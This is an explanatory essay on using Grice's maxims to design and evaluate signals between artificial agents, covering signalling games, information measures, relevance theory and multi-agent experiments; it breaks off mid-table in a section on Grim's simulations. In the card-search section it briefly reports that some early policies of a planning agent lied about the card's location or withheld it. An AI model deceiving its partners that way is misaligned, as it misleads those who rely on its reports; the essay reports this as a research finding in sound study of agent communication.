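# Grice's maxims as a guide to designing signals between artificial agents

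## What did Grice propose, and what is a signal between artificial agents?

Grice's maxims are guidelines for cooperative conversation: say enough but not too much, say what is true and supported, be relevant, and be clear. The philosopher Paul Grice set them out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) to explain how people mean more than they literally say. Researchers have since applied them to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal, and to the signals these agents send one another. A signal is anything one agent emits that another can act on, such as an English sentence, a symbol that means nothing outside the task, or a string of numbers.

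Recent work on AI still draws on Grice. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a study of the protocols AI agents use to exchange messages, cites his framework among the ideas from human communication that could guide protocol design. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), which concerns honesty in AI systems, restates the maxims as the way to cooperate in one kind of conversation, where people pool information or build a shared picture of the world.

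### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Grice argued that remarks in a conversation are usually connected because the participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept, which makes some remarks unsuitable at each stage. Under his cooperative principle, each participant should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He made this very general principle more specific with maxims in four categories, whose names he took from Kant. He saw talking as one kind of rational, purposeful behaviour, so he also gave each category a parallel from shared practical work.

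| Category | What its maxims ask | Grice's parallel from shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the current purposes require. Give no more than that. | Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, and neither two nor six. |
| Quality | Try to make the contribution true. Say nothing you believe to be false, and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence. | Someone baking a cake who needs sugar does not expect salt. |
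| Relation | Be relevant. | Someone mixing ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, which may be useful later. |
| Manner | Be perspicuous, that is, clear. Avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief and be orderly. | A helper makes it plain what he is contributing and gets on with it. |

The maxims do not all carry the same weight. People judge a liar more harshly than a long-winded speaker, and Grice considered leaving the ban on saying false things off the list because the other maxims seem to apply only once a speaker meets it. He kept it because it helps to generate implied meanings much as the others do. He had more doubt about the second Quantity maxim, since giving surplus information might only waste time and not be a failure of cooperation. Surplus information can also raise side issues, and hearers may look for a point in it when there is none, but a rule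 of relevance might already deal with both problems.

Grice left relevance undefined, admitting that he found it exceedingly difficult to say what kinds of relevance there are, how they shift during a conversation, and how people can legitimately change the subject. People can converse without a definition, but a programmer who wants an agent to "be relevant" has to supply one.

Grice also conceded that he had written the maxims as if the only purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible. He called this too narrow and said the scheme should also cover influencing or directing what others do. This matters for artificial agents because most of their signals exist to change what another agent does next.

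Grice's maxims describe what cooperative people do and expect of one another, although they are worded as commands. He wanted to know why it is reasonable for people to behave this way. One answer, which he thought dull but adequate at a certain level, is that they do so out of habit, because they learn to talk this way in childhood and telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. For a time he preferred to think of conversation as an unspoken contract, like the one between a stranded driver and a passer-by who helps fix the car. The two share an immediate aim, even if each wants the car for himself afterwards. Their contributions have to fit together, and neither may simply leave. Grice gave up this idea because it fit quarrels and letters badly.

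Grice hoped to show instead that following the maxims is rational. He reasoned that anyone who cares about the goals central to communication, such as getting information or influencing others, has an interest in taking part in conversations, and that those conversations are worthwhile only if the participants broadly follow the maxims. He was uncertain whether anyone could establish this. Because the argument depends on goals and payoffs and on nothing peculiar to humans, researchers can try it out on machines by building agents only to maximize a shared payoff and examining the messages they send.

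### Breaking a maxim, and implying something

A speaker can fail to meet a maxim in several ways, and Grice separated them because a hearer should draw different conclusions from each. A speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead the hearer. A speaker who opts out makes it plain that he will not cooperate as the maxim requires, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed.

Sometimes two maxims clash. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France. One would like to visit a friend on the way and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be useful, but naming a town would have meant saying something without adequate evidence. The hearer can conclude that the speaker does not know which town the friend lives in.

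A speaker flouts a maxim by breaking it blatantly and meaning the hearer to notice. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher plainly knows more, knows the reader wants more, and was willing to write. The reader can make sense of the letter only by supposing that the teacher thinks poorly of the pupil's philosophy but would rather not write that down.

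Research on artificial agents often uses "flouting" more loosely than Grice did. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) apply the term to any message that falls short of a maxim, including one that is muddled by accident. In Grice's sense, an accidental muddle breaches the maxim of Manner but is not flouting, because nobody meant it to be noticed. A receiver that treats such an accident as deliberate will infer a hidden meaning that the sender never intended.

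What the teacher conveys without writing it is an implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker gets across beyond what he has said. His simplest example involves no broken maxim. A man standing beside a car that will not move says that he is out of petrol. A passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." Taken literally, the reply gives the location of a garage and nothing else. The driver gets further in three steps:

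1. He presumes that the passer-by is cooperating, and so that the reply is relevant.
2. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was, or at least might be, open and selling petrol.
3. The passer-by can expect the driver to work this out, and has done nothing to stop him.

So the passer-by has implicated that the garage may well be open. These steps correspond to the three conditions in Grice's definition of a conversational implicature. He also required that the inference can be set out as an argument, even if the hearer grasps it immediately. The argument draws on the ordinary meanings of the words, the context, background knowledge, and both parties' assumption that they share all of these. Its conclusion can be false even when the remark is true, since the garage may exist but be shut.

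Later theorists have revised Grice's principles or replaced them with a single principle of communicative efficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists standing objections to Grice's principles, including that they predict too many implicatures, that they conflict with each other, and that speakers often have goals other than the ones the principles assume.

### Signals that start without a meaning

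The stranded driver and the passer-by both speak English, but two programs joined by a communication channel may share no language. Their signals would then have no literal meaning for an implicature to build on. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis proposed what is now the standard model of how signals could acquire meanings.

Lewis wanted to defend the common view that language rests on convention. W. V. Quine and others had objected that a convention is an agreement, and that people could hardly have agreed on the first language without already having one. Lewis replied that conventions can develop without agreement wherever people face what he called a coordination problem, in which each person wants to fit in with what the others do and more than one arrangement would work. For example, in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls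 after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit of letting the original caller call back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well if everyone had shared it.

A signalling game is a coordination problem about meaning. Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes the simplest version. Chance picks one of two states of the world. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and chooses one of two acts. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver picks it, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0. Suppose that the sender always uses different signals for different states, and that the receiver always responds to different signals with different acts. Each then has just two strategies, and the payoffs are these:

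| | Receiver does act 1 on signal A, act 2 on signal B | Receiver does act 2 on signal A, act 1 on signal B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender uses A for state 1, B for state 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender uses B for state 1, A for state 2** | 0 | 1 |

In the top left cell, state 1 produces signal A, and signal A produces act 1, which is the right act. In the bottom right cell, both players have swapped the signals, so state 1 produces signal B, and signal B produces act 1. Both combinations earn the full payoff every time. Lewis called such combinations signalling systems, and signal A is no better a name for state 1 than signal B. If only one player swaps the signals, as in the other two cells, every act is wrong. The signals in those cells still distinguish the states perfectly, so measuring the information they carry would not reveal the error.

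*Convention for One* (2026) gives a domestic example with the same structure. A woman who wakes at night cannot remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping the medicine bottle over after taking it. An overturned bottle means "taken" and an upright one means "not taken", though she could just as easily have chosen the reverse. She is the sender earlier in the night and the receiver later.

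The players in this game can also get stuck using signals that communicate nothing. If the sender picks signals at random, the receiver has no reason to attend to them, and when the two states are equally likely, its acts are right half the time. The sender, in turn, has no reason to choose signals with care if the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

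Very simple learners can nevertheless reach a signalling system. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, explains one common learning rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, holding one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the urn for the state or signal it observes, then puts the ball back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. With two options, one success raises the chance of making the same choice next time from one half to two thirds. For two equally likely states, Skyrms reports a proof that this process ends in a signalling system with probability one. The players need no thoughts or intentions, whereas Grice, in other work, explained meaning by what speakers intend.

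### The agents, and what researchers use the maxims for

The artificial agents in this research differ mainly in where their signals get their meanings. Some are planners with a ready-made vocabulary. Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, built two programs that search a maze-like board of 231 squares and must both end up on the ace of spades. Each program has access to its own position but not its partner's, and detects the card only when standing on it. Messages are simple English descriptions of places, such as "top right". The researchers took the meanings from records of people playing a similar game, counting which squares players stood on when they gave each description of their position. Using these meanings, a planner can estimate how a message would change its partner's beliefs and whether it is worth sending.

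Other agents have to develop a code while they learn the task, which is called emergent communication. In one task from *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), the sender and the receiver each see a picture of a different handwritten digit. The sender transmits one of 20 symbols, and the receiver must name the sum of the two digits. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right. No symbol stands for any digit at the start. Such agents often run into the dead end described above and never begin to use the channel.

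Language-model agents write ordinary text, whose meanings they learned in training. VanderHoeven and colleagues studied teams in which three "Directors" each see one side of a block structure and instruct a "Builder", the only agent that can move the blocks. Because the Directors already have the words they need, the hard part is choosing facts the Builder lacks and stating them so that the Builder places the right block.

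Researchers have used the maxims with such agents in three separate ways. One is to predict what rational agents will do. Vogel and colleagues asked whether planners that were not programmed with the maxims would still send truthful, informative and relevant messages when each agent reasoned about its partner's beliefs and tried to maximise their joint payoff. Used this way, the maxims are a hypothesis that the agents' behaviour can count against.

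The maxims can also supply a training objective. Eccles and colleagues took from Grice the idea of an informative, relevant speaker and a listener who assumes the speaker is both. They turned it into two additions to the learning process. One encourages the sender to send different messages in different situations, and the other encourages the receiver to act differently on different messages. They warned that most behaviour that scores well on these additions gets little reward on the task. A message can be informative without being relevant, because much of what a sender has seen doesn't help the receiver. They intended the additions only to get agents using the channel, after which the ordinary reward could shape a useful code.

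The maxims can also serve as a checklist for faults in messages. VanderHoeven and colleagues predicted that false or irrelevant instructions in the block game would lead to moves that fail outright. Incomplete, padded or ambiguous instructions would lead to legal moves that put the wrong block in place or the right block in the wrong place. To test a prediction like this, a researcher has to know what information the sender had when it wrote the message. This is easy in the block game because the simulator generates each Director's private view.

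## What does each maxim require of a signal?

A program can measure most of what the maxims require using two quantities. Mutual information is the number of bits the receiver learns from a signal about what the sender has seen. The value of a signal is the amount by which it raises the receiver's expected payoff.

A small task shows how much the two can differ. A parcel lies in one of four rooms, either a front or back bedroom upstairs or a front or back study downstairs. It is red or blue, and all eight combinations of room and colour are equally likely. The sender sees the parcel. The receiver sees only the signal, then searches one room and scores 1 if the parcel is there and 0 otherwise. Signals consist of bits, and each bit sent subtracts 0.05 from the score.

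### Measuring information and value

Mutual information builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty as roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out the truth. If each state s has probability P(s), the entropy is:

H(S) = Σ P(s) × log₂(1 / P(s))

The parcel's entropy is 3 bits, because two questions find the room and one finds the colour. A message m changes the probabilities and therefore the entropy. Mutual information is the average reduction across all the messages the sender might send:

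I(S; M) = H(S) − Σ P(m) × H(S | m)

Van Rooy points out in *Utility, informativity and protocols* that a single message can leave the receiver less certain than before. For example, a receiver who learns that someone has moved a parcel from its usual place would be less sure where it is. The average reduction in uncertainty over all messages is never negative, and it is zero only when the messages are independent of the state.

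The formula for value also needs the receiver's payoffs. Let U(a, s) be what the receiver earns by doing act a in state s. For each message, work out the new probabilities, find the act with the highest expected payoff, and average the results over the messages. Then subtract what the receiver could expect with no message at all:

V(M) = Σ P(m) × maxₐ Σ P(s | m) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σ P(s) U(a, s)

Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. Van Rooy uses it to measure how useful a question is, treating the possible answers as the messages. The value is never negative, because a receiver that understands the messages can always ignore them. It is zero when no message would change what the receiver does. The formula doesn't include a penalty for sending, so the last column below subtracts 0.05 per bit from the expected payoff.

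| Signal | Bits sent | Mutual information | Expected payoff | Value | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One of two rooms (the floor) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The room | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Room and colour | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Room, right 70% of the time | 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

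The best signal satisfies both Quantity maxims by giving the receiver as much information as it needs and no more. If the sender knows the room but names only the floor, it gives too little, and the pair earns half of what it would have earned had the sender named the room. A sender that names the colour as well as the room loses 0.05 for a bit that the receiver cannot use.

Relation explains the difference between signalling the colour and signalling the floor. Each signal carries one bit, but the colour is useless to a receiver that has to pick a room, and sending it is worse than staying silent. *The relevant relevance* (1991) argues that relevance, in the sense that matters for implicature, is usefulness for the goals of the conversation, and that no account based only on topic, meaning or inference can replace it. Benz notes that decision theory already has a definition of this kind,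 in which relevance is the value of information to one agent's decision problem. By that definition, colour can become relevant without a change of topic. If red parcels always went upstairs and blue ones downstairs, "red" would be as useful as "upstairs".

Quality is harder to capture. Suppose the sender's report of the room is right 70% of the time and the errors fall evenly on the other three rooms. After hearing a report, the receiver assigns a probability of 0.7 to the reported room and 0.1 to each of the others. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.36, so the report carries 0.64 bits. That is less than the floor signal carries, yet the unreliable report yields a higher payoff, even after the deduction for its extra bit.

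Neither formula measures whether a signal is true. A sender that always names the other room on the same floor still gets the maximum score on both, just as swapped signals in the signalling game still distinguish the states. Testing for Quality therefore requires fixing each signal's meaning in advance, which neither formula does, so that a researcher can compare that meaning with the parcel's location.

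The second part of Quality bans saying things without adequate evidence, and how much is adequate can be calculated from the payoffs, including the loss from a mistake. Suppose a sender's evidence always gives one room probability p and leaves the other three equally likely. Naming the likeliest room earns p − 0.10 and silence earns 0.25, so the report is worth sending when p is above 0.35. If searching a wrong room loses 1 and the receiver may also stay put and earn nothing, the threshold rises to 0.55.

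### When information and value agree

In one kind of task, mutual information does measure what a signal is worth. Van Rooy explains this with a weather forecaster who announces a probability for each kind of weather. A client wants to pay him so that he does best by announcing the probabilities he really holds, and so that the payment depends only on the probability he gave to the weather that occurred. Bernardo proved in 1979 that, with more than two kinds of weather, the payment has to be a logarithm of that probability, apart from some constants. Under such a scheme, the value of a piece of information is its mutual information with the weather, multiplied by a constant.

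The floor signal becomes the better of the two if the receiver in the parcel task instead announces a probability for each room and scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. With no signal, it gives each room a probability of a quarter and scores −2. The floor signal raises the score to −1, while the 70% report raises it only to −1.36. Mutual information is therefore a sound measure of a signal's worth when the receiver's job is to hold accurate beliefs, but it can mislead when the receiver has to pick one act and gets nothing for coming close.

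Van Rooy observes that the measured usefulness of an answer depends crucially on the receiver's decision criterion. A very cautious receiver might judge each room only by the worst possible outcome of searching there. For this receiver, only a fully reliable report of the room has any value. The floor signal and the 70% report are both worthless because each leaves open the possibility of finding nothing.

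Designers who score messages one at a time must also choose a scoring method. Suppose the receiver already planned to search the front bedroom. One method compares the act the receiver chooses after the message with the act it had planned. "Front bedroom" then scores 0, because the plan stays the same, and each of the other three room names scores 1. A second method, which van Rooy also considers, compares the receiver's expected payoff before and after the message. Every room name then scores 0.75. Both methods average 0.75 over the four messages, so they give the code as a whole the same score. But a designer who used the first method to reward a sender would give it nothing for confirming the receiver's plan.

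### Ambiguous words and vague words

Manner includes a ban on ambiguity, but in the parcel task ambiguity needs no separate measure, because it counts as a breach of the first Quantity maxim. Suppose the sender can say only "upstairs" or "downstairs". These words are vague, because each covers two rooms. If the sender can say only "the bedroom" or "the study", the words are ambiguous, because the sender means one particular room and the receiver cannot tell which. Either way, the receiver is left with two equally likely rooms, the signal carries 1 bit, the expected payoff is 0.50 and the net score is 0.45. The results are the same because the formulas use only the probabilities that link signals to states, and both codes have the same probabilities.

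Ambiguity is sometimes even useful. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey of how people and machines use language in context, note that speakers may use it strategically to communicate efficiently. Someone in a kitchen who asks for "the knife" can let the other person work out from the cooking whether to pass the bread knife or the steak knife. Similarly, if both agents already know that the parcel is in one of the front rooms, "the bedroom" identifies the room with one bit and scores 0.95, higher than any signal in the table.

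The two signals still differ in what the sender and receiver believe about each other. A sender that says "upstairs" can expect the receiver to need more help. A sender that says "the bedroom", without noticing that there are two, believes it has already given the answer and has no reason to send anything else. This difference does not affect the payoff from a single search, but in a longer exchange it determines whether the sender goes on to correct the misunderstanding.

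### Writing the maxims as rules

Monz, in *Modeling Ambiguity in a Multi-Agent System*, took this difference seriously and wrote some of the maxims as conditions in logic. His agents have one communicative act, in which one agent tells a group a sentence. A sentence may have several readings. The conditions rely on common knowledge, which a group has when everyone in it knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An agent may tell the group a sentence only if it has a reading that meets these conditions:

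1. Quality: the sender knows that the reading is true.
2. Quantity: the sender knows that the reading is not already common knowledge in the group.
3. Manner: for every other reading of the sentence, the sender knows that the group already has common knowledge either that it is true or that it is false.

The third condition explains why "the bedroom" was harmless when both agents knew the parcel was in a front room. The receiver could discard the other reading, the back bedroom, because the agents shared the knowledge that it was false. The receiver can also discard a reading that everyone already knows to be true, because it would add no information. Monz also requires that the intended reading be common knowledge after the telling.

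If the three conditions are hard constraints, so that an agent cannot speak unless it meets them, the result always follows. Agents can still use sentences with several readings, but the hearer always knows which one the sender meant. If the conditions are only defaults, an agent can break one and the result may fail. In Monz's example, Agent 1 knows one fact, p, and is unsure about a second, q. Agent 2 knows both. Agent 1 utters a sentence that could mean either. Agent 2 assumes that Agent 1 is following the rules and has to consider four explanations. Agent 1 may have meant p or may have meant q, and in each case may be unsure of the other fact or know it to be false. Agent 1 has broken the Manner condition without knowing it. Treating the sentence as "p or q" would miss this, because a plain "p or q" would become common knowledge as it stood, with no hidden intention for Agent 2 to recover.

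Rules like these suit a programmer, who can check them before a message goes out. The definitions of message meaning in KQML and ACL, two languages for communication between software agents, also draw on Grice's principles. But Monz's conditions are poor at separating good parcel signals from bad ones. Sending the colour is worse than silence, yet it passes all three conditions because the sender knows the colour, the receiver does not, and "red" has only one reading. Sending the floor also passes, even when the sender knows the exact room, because the Quantity condition requires only that the message contain something new. The 70% report fails Quality because the sender does not know that it is true, even though it scores 0.60 against 0.25 for silence. These problems arise partly because Monz left out Relation and partly because his logic cannot express that something is probably true. He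 called the framework a rough idea and left other pragmatic principles for later work.

### The complaint that the maxims overlap and leave too much open

The signal that gives both room and colour loses 0.05 compared with the one that gives only the room. That loss could equally count as a breach of the second Quantity maxim, because the signal gives more than the receiver needs, of Relation, because the colour is irrelevant, or of Manner, because the signal is longer than it has to be. Wilson and Sperber (1981), in *On Grice's theory of conversation*, argued that hearers do not need every maxim independently to work out implicatures, and that the maxims reduce to a principle of relevance. An engineer who adds up the breaches of each maxim may therefore be counting one fault three times.

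A net score avoids double counting but doesn't show which fault occurred. For example, a code that uses 3 bits to name the room when 2 would do scores 0.85, the same as the room-and-colour signal. Mutual information distinguishes them, because the inefficient code carries 2 bits of information and the room-and-colour signal carries 3. The first sender needs a shorter code, while the second needs to leave out the colour.

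The second half of the complaint is that the maxims do not settle what a sender should do. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) think that systems that talk with people should follow the maxims, but that the content of each maxim is underdetermined, because what satisfies it changes with the setting, the background knowledge and what the parties expect. In the parcel task, "as informative as required" has a definite meaning only because the payoffs and the penalty for each bit were given. Benz identifies a related weakness in informal arguments from relevance to an implicature. A conclusion and its opposite can both be called relevant, so calling one of them relevant does not establish that the speaker meant it.

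According to *Conversational implicature* (Allott, 2018), Grice wanted to show how implicatures could arise in principle, while later linguists have tried to model how hearers actually derive them. Such a model needs a procedure that a mind can carry out, which gave Grice's followers a practical reason to look for something simpler than his maxims. Both of the main schools that followed him proposed fewer principles.

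### Horn's two principles

The linguist Horn, in *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, sees no special authority in Grice's four categories . He keeps Quality separate, quoting a later remark of Grice's that false information is not an inferior kind of information but no information at all. He sorts everything else into two principles that pull in opposite directions:

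- The Q principle serves the hearer: say as much as you can. It takes in the first Quantity maxim and the bans on obscurity and ambiguity.
- The R principle serves the speaker: say no more than you must. It takes in Relation, the second Quantity maxim, brevity and orderliness.

The two principles limit each other. Horn finds this in Grice's first Quantity maxim, under which a speaker gives only as much information "as is required". Like Grice, Horn finds the second Quantity maxim hard to separate from Relation. He groups ambiguity with too little information, which matches what happened with "upstairs" and "the bedroom".

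George Kingsley Zipf described two opposed economies. Unchecked, the speaker's economy would lead to one word that covers all meanings, and the hearer's to a separate word for each meaning. With eight possible parcels, the first extreme amounts to silence and the second to reporting both room and colour every time. The best code lies between these extremes and has four words.

A designer can therefore check that a signal is true and then weigh its usefulness to the receiver against its length, rather than work through a checklist. The system needs to reward signals for what the receiver can do with them and penalize them for length. Fried and colleagues note that pressures to be informative and concise already appear explicitly in computational models such as the Rational Speech Act model, in which sender and receiver reason about each other's choices.

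Horn's principles include no rule for weighing Q against R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two sentences. "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own, which Horn explains by R because the speaker left out what the hearer could fill in. "He entered a house" suggests that the house was not his own, which Horn explains by Q because the speaker would have said so if it were. Horn's critics ask what in the principles determines that R applies to fingers and Q to houses. Without an independent way to tell which applies, the principles can explain either interpretation after the fact but can't predict which one a hearer will reach.

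In an artificial task the designer sets the weights, and a small change in them can abruptly change which signal is best. Suppose each bit of the parcel signal reduces the reward by c. The reward is then 1 − 2c for naming the room, 0.5 − c for naming the floor, and 0.25 for silence. Naming the room is best when c is below 0.375, and silence is best when c is above that. Naming the floor is never best, so as c rises the best choice switches directly from the precise signal to silence, skipping the vaguer one.

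Horn also draws on Zipf's observation that frequent words tend to be short. Suppose the parcel is in the front bedroom half the time, in the back bedroom a quarter of the time, and in each study an eighth of the time. Signals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits can then identify the room using 1.75 bits on average instead of 2. In *Conversational Implicatures and Communication Theory*, van Rooy sees major problems in reducing Grice's maxims to two such principles. He proposes optimal relevance and optimal coding instead, and formulates both with Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. This split lets an engineer first decide what the receiver needs and then look for the shortest way to encode it.

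A signal's length can affect its meaning. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests a less direct one. Horn calls this the division of pragmatic labour, in which speakers use the short, standard form for standard situations and the longer form for unusual ones. A receiver that reasons this way will infer unusual situations that do not exist if its partner pads messages for no reason.

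### One notion of relevance

*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) drops the maxims, along with the cooperative principle. It defines the relevance of any input, such as a remark or the sight of a late train, by two factors. Other things being equal, an input is more relevant the more worthwhile differences it makes to a person's picture of the world, such as true new conclusions or corrected mistakes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process.

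Their example is Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and phones her host to ask about dinner. Hearing that there will be chicken is more relevant to her than hearing that there will be meat, because she can conclude everything from it that she could from "meat", and more. It is also more relevant than hearing that either there will be chicken or 72 minus 26 is not 46. That answer is logically equivalent to "chicken", but she has to do arithmetic to work that out. If the receiver could do the sum without effort, "chicken" and the longer answer would have the same mutual information and the same value.

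The first change for a designer, then, is to penalize the receiver's work as well as the signal's length. A short code may not be worth using if it takes long computation to unpack. This change also restores a separate penalty for ambiguity because, as Wilson and Sperber point out, a hearer faced with two competing interpretations must make an extra effort to choose between them. If the penalty for that effort were 0.01 in the parcel task, "the bedroom" would score 0.44 and "upstairs" would stay at 0.45.

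The second change concerns truth. Wilson and Sperber treat the expectation of truthfulness as a by-product of the expectation of relevance. They cite experiments in which strangers were asked for the time and either rounded it or gave it to the minute, depending on subtle clues about why the person asking wanted to know. A rounded time is usually false, strictly speaking, but does no harm if the person only wants to know whether it is nearly lunchtime. Similarly, an agent that rounds its coordinates violates a strict reading of Quality, but does no harm if the receiver doesn't need the exact position.

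Here the two replies lead to different designs. Suppose a sender can have only one of two sensors: one always identifies the floor correctly, and the other identifies the room correctly 70% of the time. A designer who follows Horn and treats truth as a precondition would choose the floor sensor, even though its signal scores 0.45 and the room report scores 0.60. A designer who puts everything on one scale would choose the room sensor. That choice is reasonable as long as the receiver knows how often the report is wrong, but it becomes dangerous if the receiver passes the report on as fact to a third agent that doesn't know the error rate.

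The standing objection to relevance theory is that nobody can measure relevance as the theory defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that any statement with one true implication in a context has infinitely many, and that there is no agreed unit for mental effort. Wilson and Sperber reply that people need only rough comparisons, since working out numerical values would itself take effort. That may be enough for a theory of human understanding, but a program that ranks messages needs a rule for combining effect with effort. Wilson and Sperber sometimes describe efficient thinking as getting the best ratio of benefit to effort, but ranking messages by ratio can give a different result from subtracting effort from benefit. Suppose that the receiver also earns 0.20 for naming the parcel's colour correctly. Reporting room and colour is then worth 0.85 for 3 bits, or 0.28 per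 bit, while reporting the room alone is worth 0.75 for 2 bits, or 0.38 per bit. The room alone has the better ratio, but the full report scores 0.05 higher if we instead subtract 0.05 for each bit.

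## Do agents with a shared goal follow the maxims unprompted?

If following the maxims is rational, as Grice hoped to show, agents rewarded only for task performance should follow them without being given rules about signalling. Fried and colleagues contrast attempts to program the maxims directly, as Monz did, with research in which maxim-like behaviour results from agents modelling one another.

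Two experiments support the idea that agents follow the maxims without being given a rule to do so. Vogel and colleagues used planners that reason about a partner's beliefs, while the philosopher Patrick Grim used agents that can do little more than copy their neighbours.

### Planning with a partner whose view is hidden

The card search run by Vogel and colleagues is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is partially observable because no agent sees the whole state of the world, and decentralised because each agent chooses its own actions from what it has observed. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) gives a standard definition with six parts, which correspond to the card search as follows:

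| Part of the model | In the card search |
|---|---|
| States | Where the two players and the card are |
| Actions | Travel to a region, search the current region or, for agents that can speak, say a phrase |
| Transitions | Travelling to a neighbouring region moves the player. Searching and speaking move nobody. |
| Observations | Whether the card is in the region just searched, and any message received |
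| Observation probabilities | A search always gives the right answer |
| Reward | A large gain when both players are on the card, and a small loss on every other step |

The reward depends only on where the players and the card are, so whether an agent's message is true affects the reward only through what its partner does next.

The simpler of the two agents, ListenerBot, cannot speak and takes no account of its partner's beliefs or actions. It assigns a probability to each place the card might be and treats a message as one more observation. Suppose it starts with 16 equally likely regions, searches one and finds nothing. Each of the other 15 now has a probability of 1/15. If it then hears "left", and the word fits only five of those regions, each of those five rises to 1/5.

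DialogBot can also speak, using five phrases for the middle, top, bottom, left and right of the board. It keeps an estimate of its partner's beliefs and works out how a phrase would change them and where the partner would go as a result. It speaks if doing so would raise the expected joint reward.

Planning this exactly is not feasible. Each agent would have to consider every sequence of actions and observations that its partner might have had. With only two possible observations per step, there are more than a million sequences after 20 steps. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which means that no efficient method can solve every case. The researchers therefore made four simplifications:

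1. They grouped the board's 231 squares into 16 regions, putting together squares that people had described in similar ways. This reduced the possible positions of two players and a card from 12,326,391 to 4,096.
2. DialogBot keeps a single averaged estimate of its partner's beliefs instead of tracking every possible history.
3. DialogBot assumes that its partner is a ListenerBot. This avoids an endless regress in which each agent models the other's model of itself.
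4. DialogBot predicts its partner's moves as if the partner were certain about the state of the world.

The third simplification is wrong whenever two DialogBots play together, because each models the other. It also means that DialogBot always expects its partner to interpret messages literally.

### What the card searchers did

The researchers tried each pairing from 500 random starting positions. A pair succeeded if both players reached the card within 50 moves.

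| Pair | Success | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| One ListenerBot, one DialogBot | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

Two ListenerBots can succeed because each keeps searching until it finds the card for itself. A DialogBot that finds the card first can save its partner the rest of the search. In the mixed pair, the ListenerBot finds the card first about half the time but can't report it.

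The two DialogBots succeeded from 31 more starts than the two ListenerBots. If the runs were independent samples, that gap would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The first DialogBot adds only 14 successes, which could be due to chance.

The baseline pair is silent, so these figures measure the benefit of talking rather than the benefit of following the maxims. Measuring the latter would require a comparison with pairs that talk but break the maxims, such as agents that name the wrong region a third of the time or describe their own position at every step. Vogel and colleagues reported no such comparison.

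DialogBot's messages are better evidence. In most games, it searched for the card and then reported where it was, so its reports were based on what it had observed. Under some of the planner's early policies, DialogBot lied about the card's location, and under others it failed to report it at all. These policies earned less reward, and better ones replaced them as planning continued. DialogBot also worked around its small vocabulary by alternating between "left" and "bottom" when the card was in the lower left corner. Together, the two words narrow the search more than either does alone.

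Lying did worse than telling the truth partly because the researchers fixed in advance what each phrase means to ListenerBot, the receiver. In the signalling game described earlier, a sender that swaps its signals does just as well if the receiver swaps its responses. ListenerBot cannot swap its responses, so a DialogBot that says "left" when the card is on the right sends its partner the wrong way, and both lose.

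Vogel and colleagues claim results for Quality, Relation and the first half of Quantity. They expect similar models to satisfy Manner and the second half of Quantity, which forbids saying too much, but do not claim to have shown this. Testing it would require a vocabulary large enough that the agent had to choose between general and specific phrases, or between short and long ones.

The reward would probably have to change as well. Every step carries the same penalty until both players arrive, whether an agent travels, searches or speaks. Once DialogBot is on the card, it has nothing else useful to do, so it can keep talking without any extra penalty.

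### Agents that copy their neighbours

Grim (2011), in *Simulating Grice*, used agents that cannot plan or model anyone's beliefs. They sit at fixed points on a grid while red, yellow and magenta events, which could be storms or swarms of locusts, occur around them. An agent gains points by acting red in a red event, and loses points if it fails to do so or acts red when there is no red event.

In each round, a random 10% of the agents can detect what is happening around them. The rest depend on signals from their immediate neighbours. An agent that hears "red" automatically acts red. After each generation of 100 rounds, every agent compares its score with its neighbours' scores and, if any neighbour has done better, copies the signalling habits of the most successful one.

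Each of these agents collects only its own points, and a sender gains nothing directly from informing its neighbours. This makes the experiment a harder test than the card search, in which both players win or lose together.

Grim turned three of the maxims into habits that could vary from agent to agent:

| Maxim | Habit that varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
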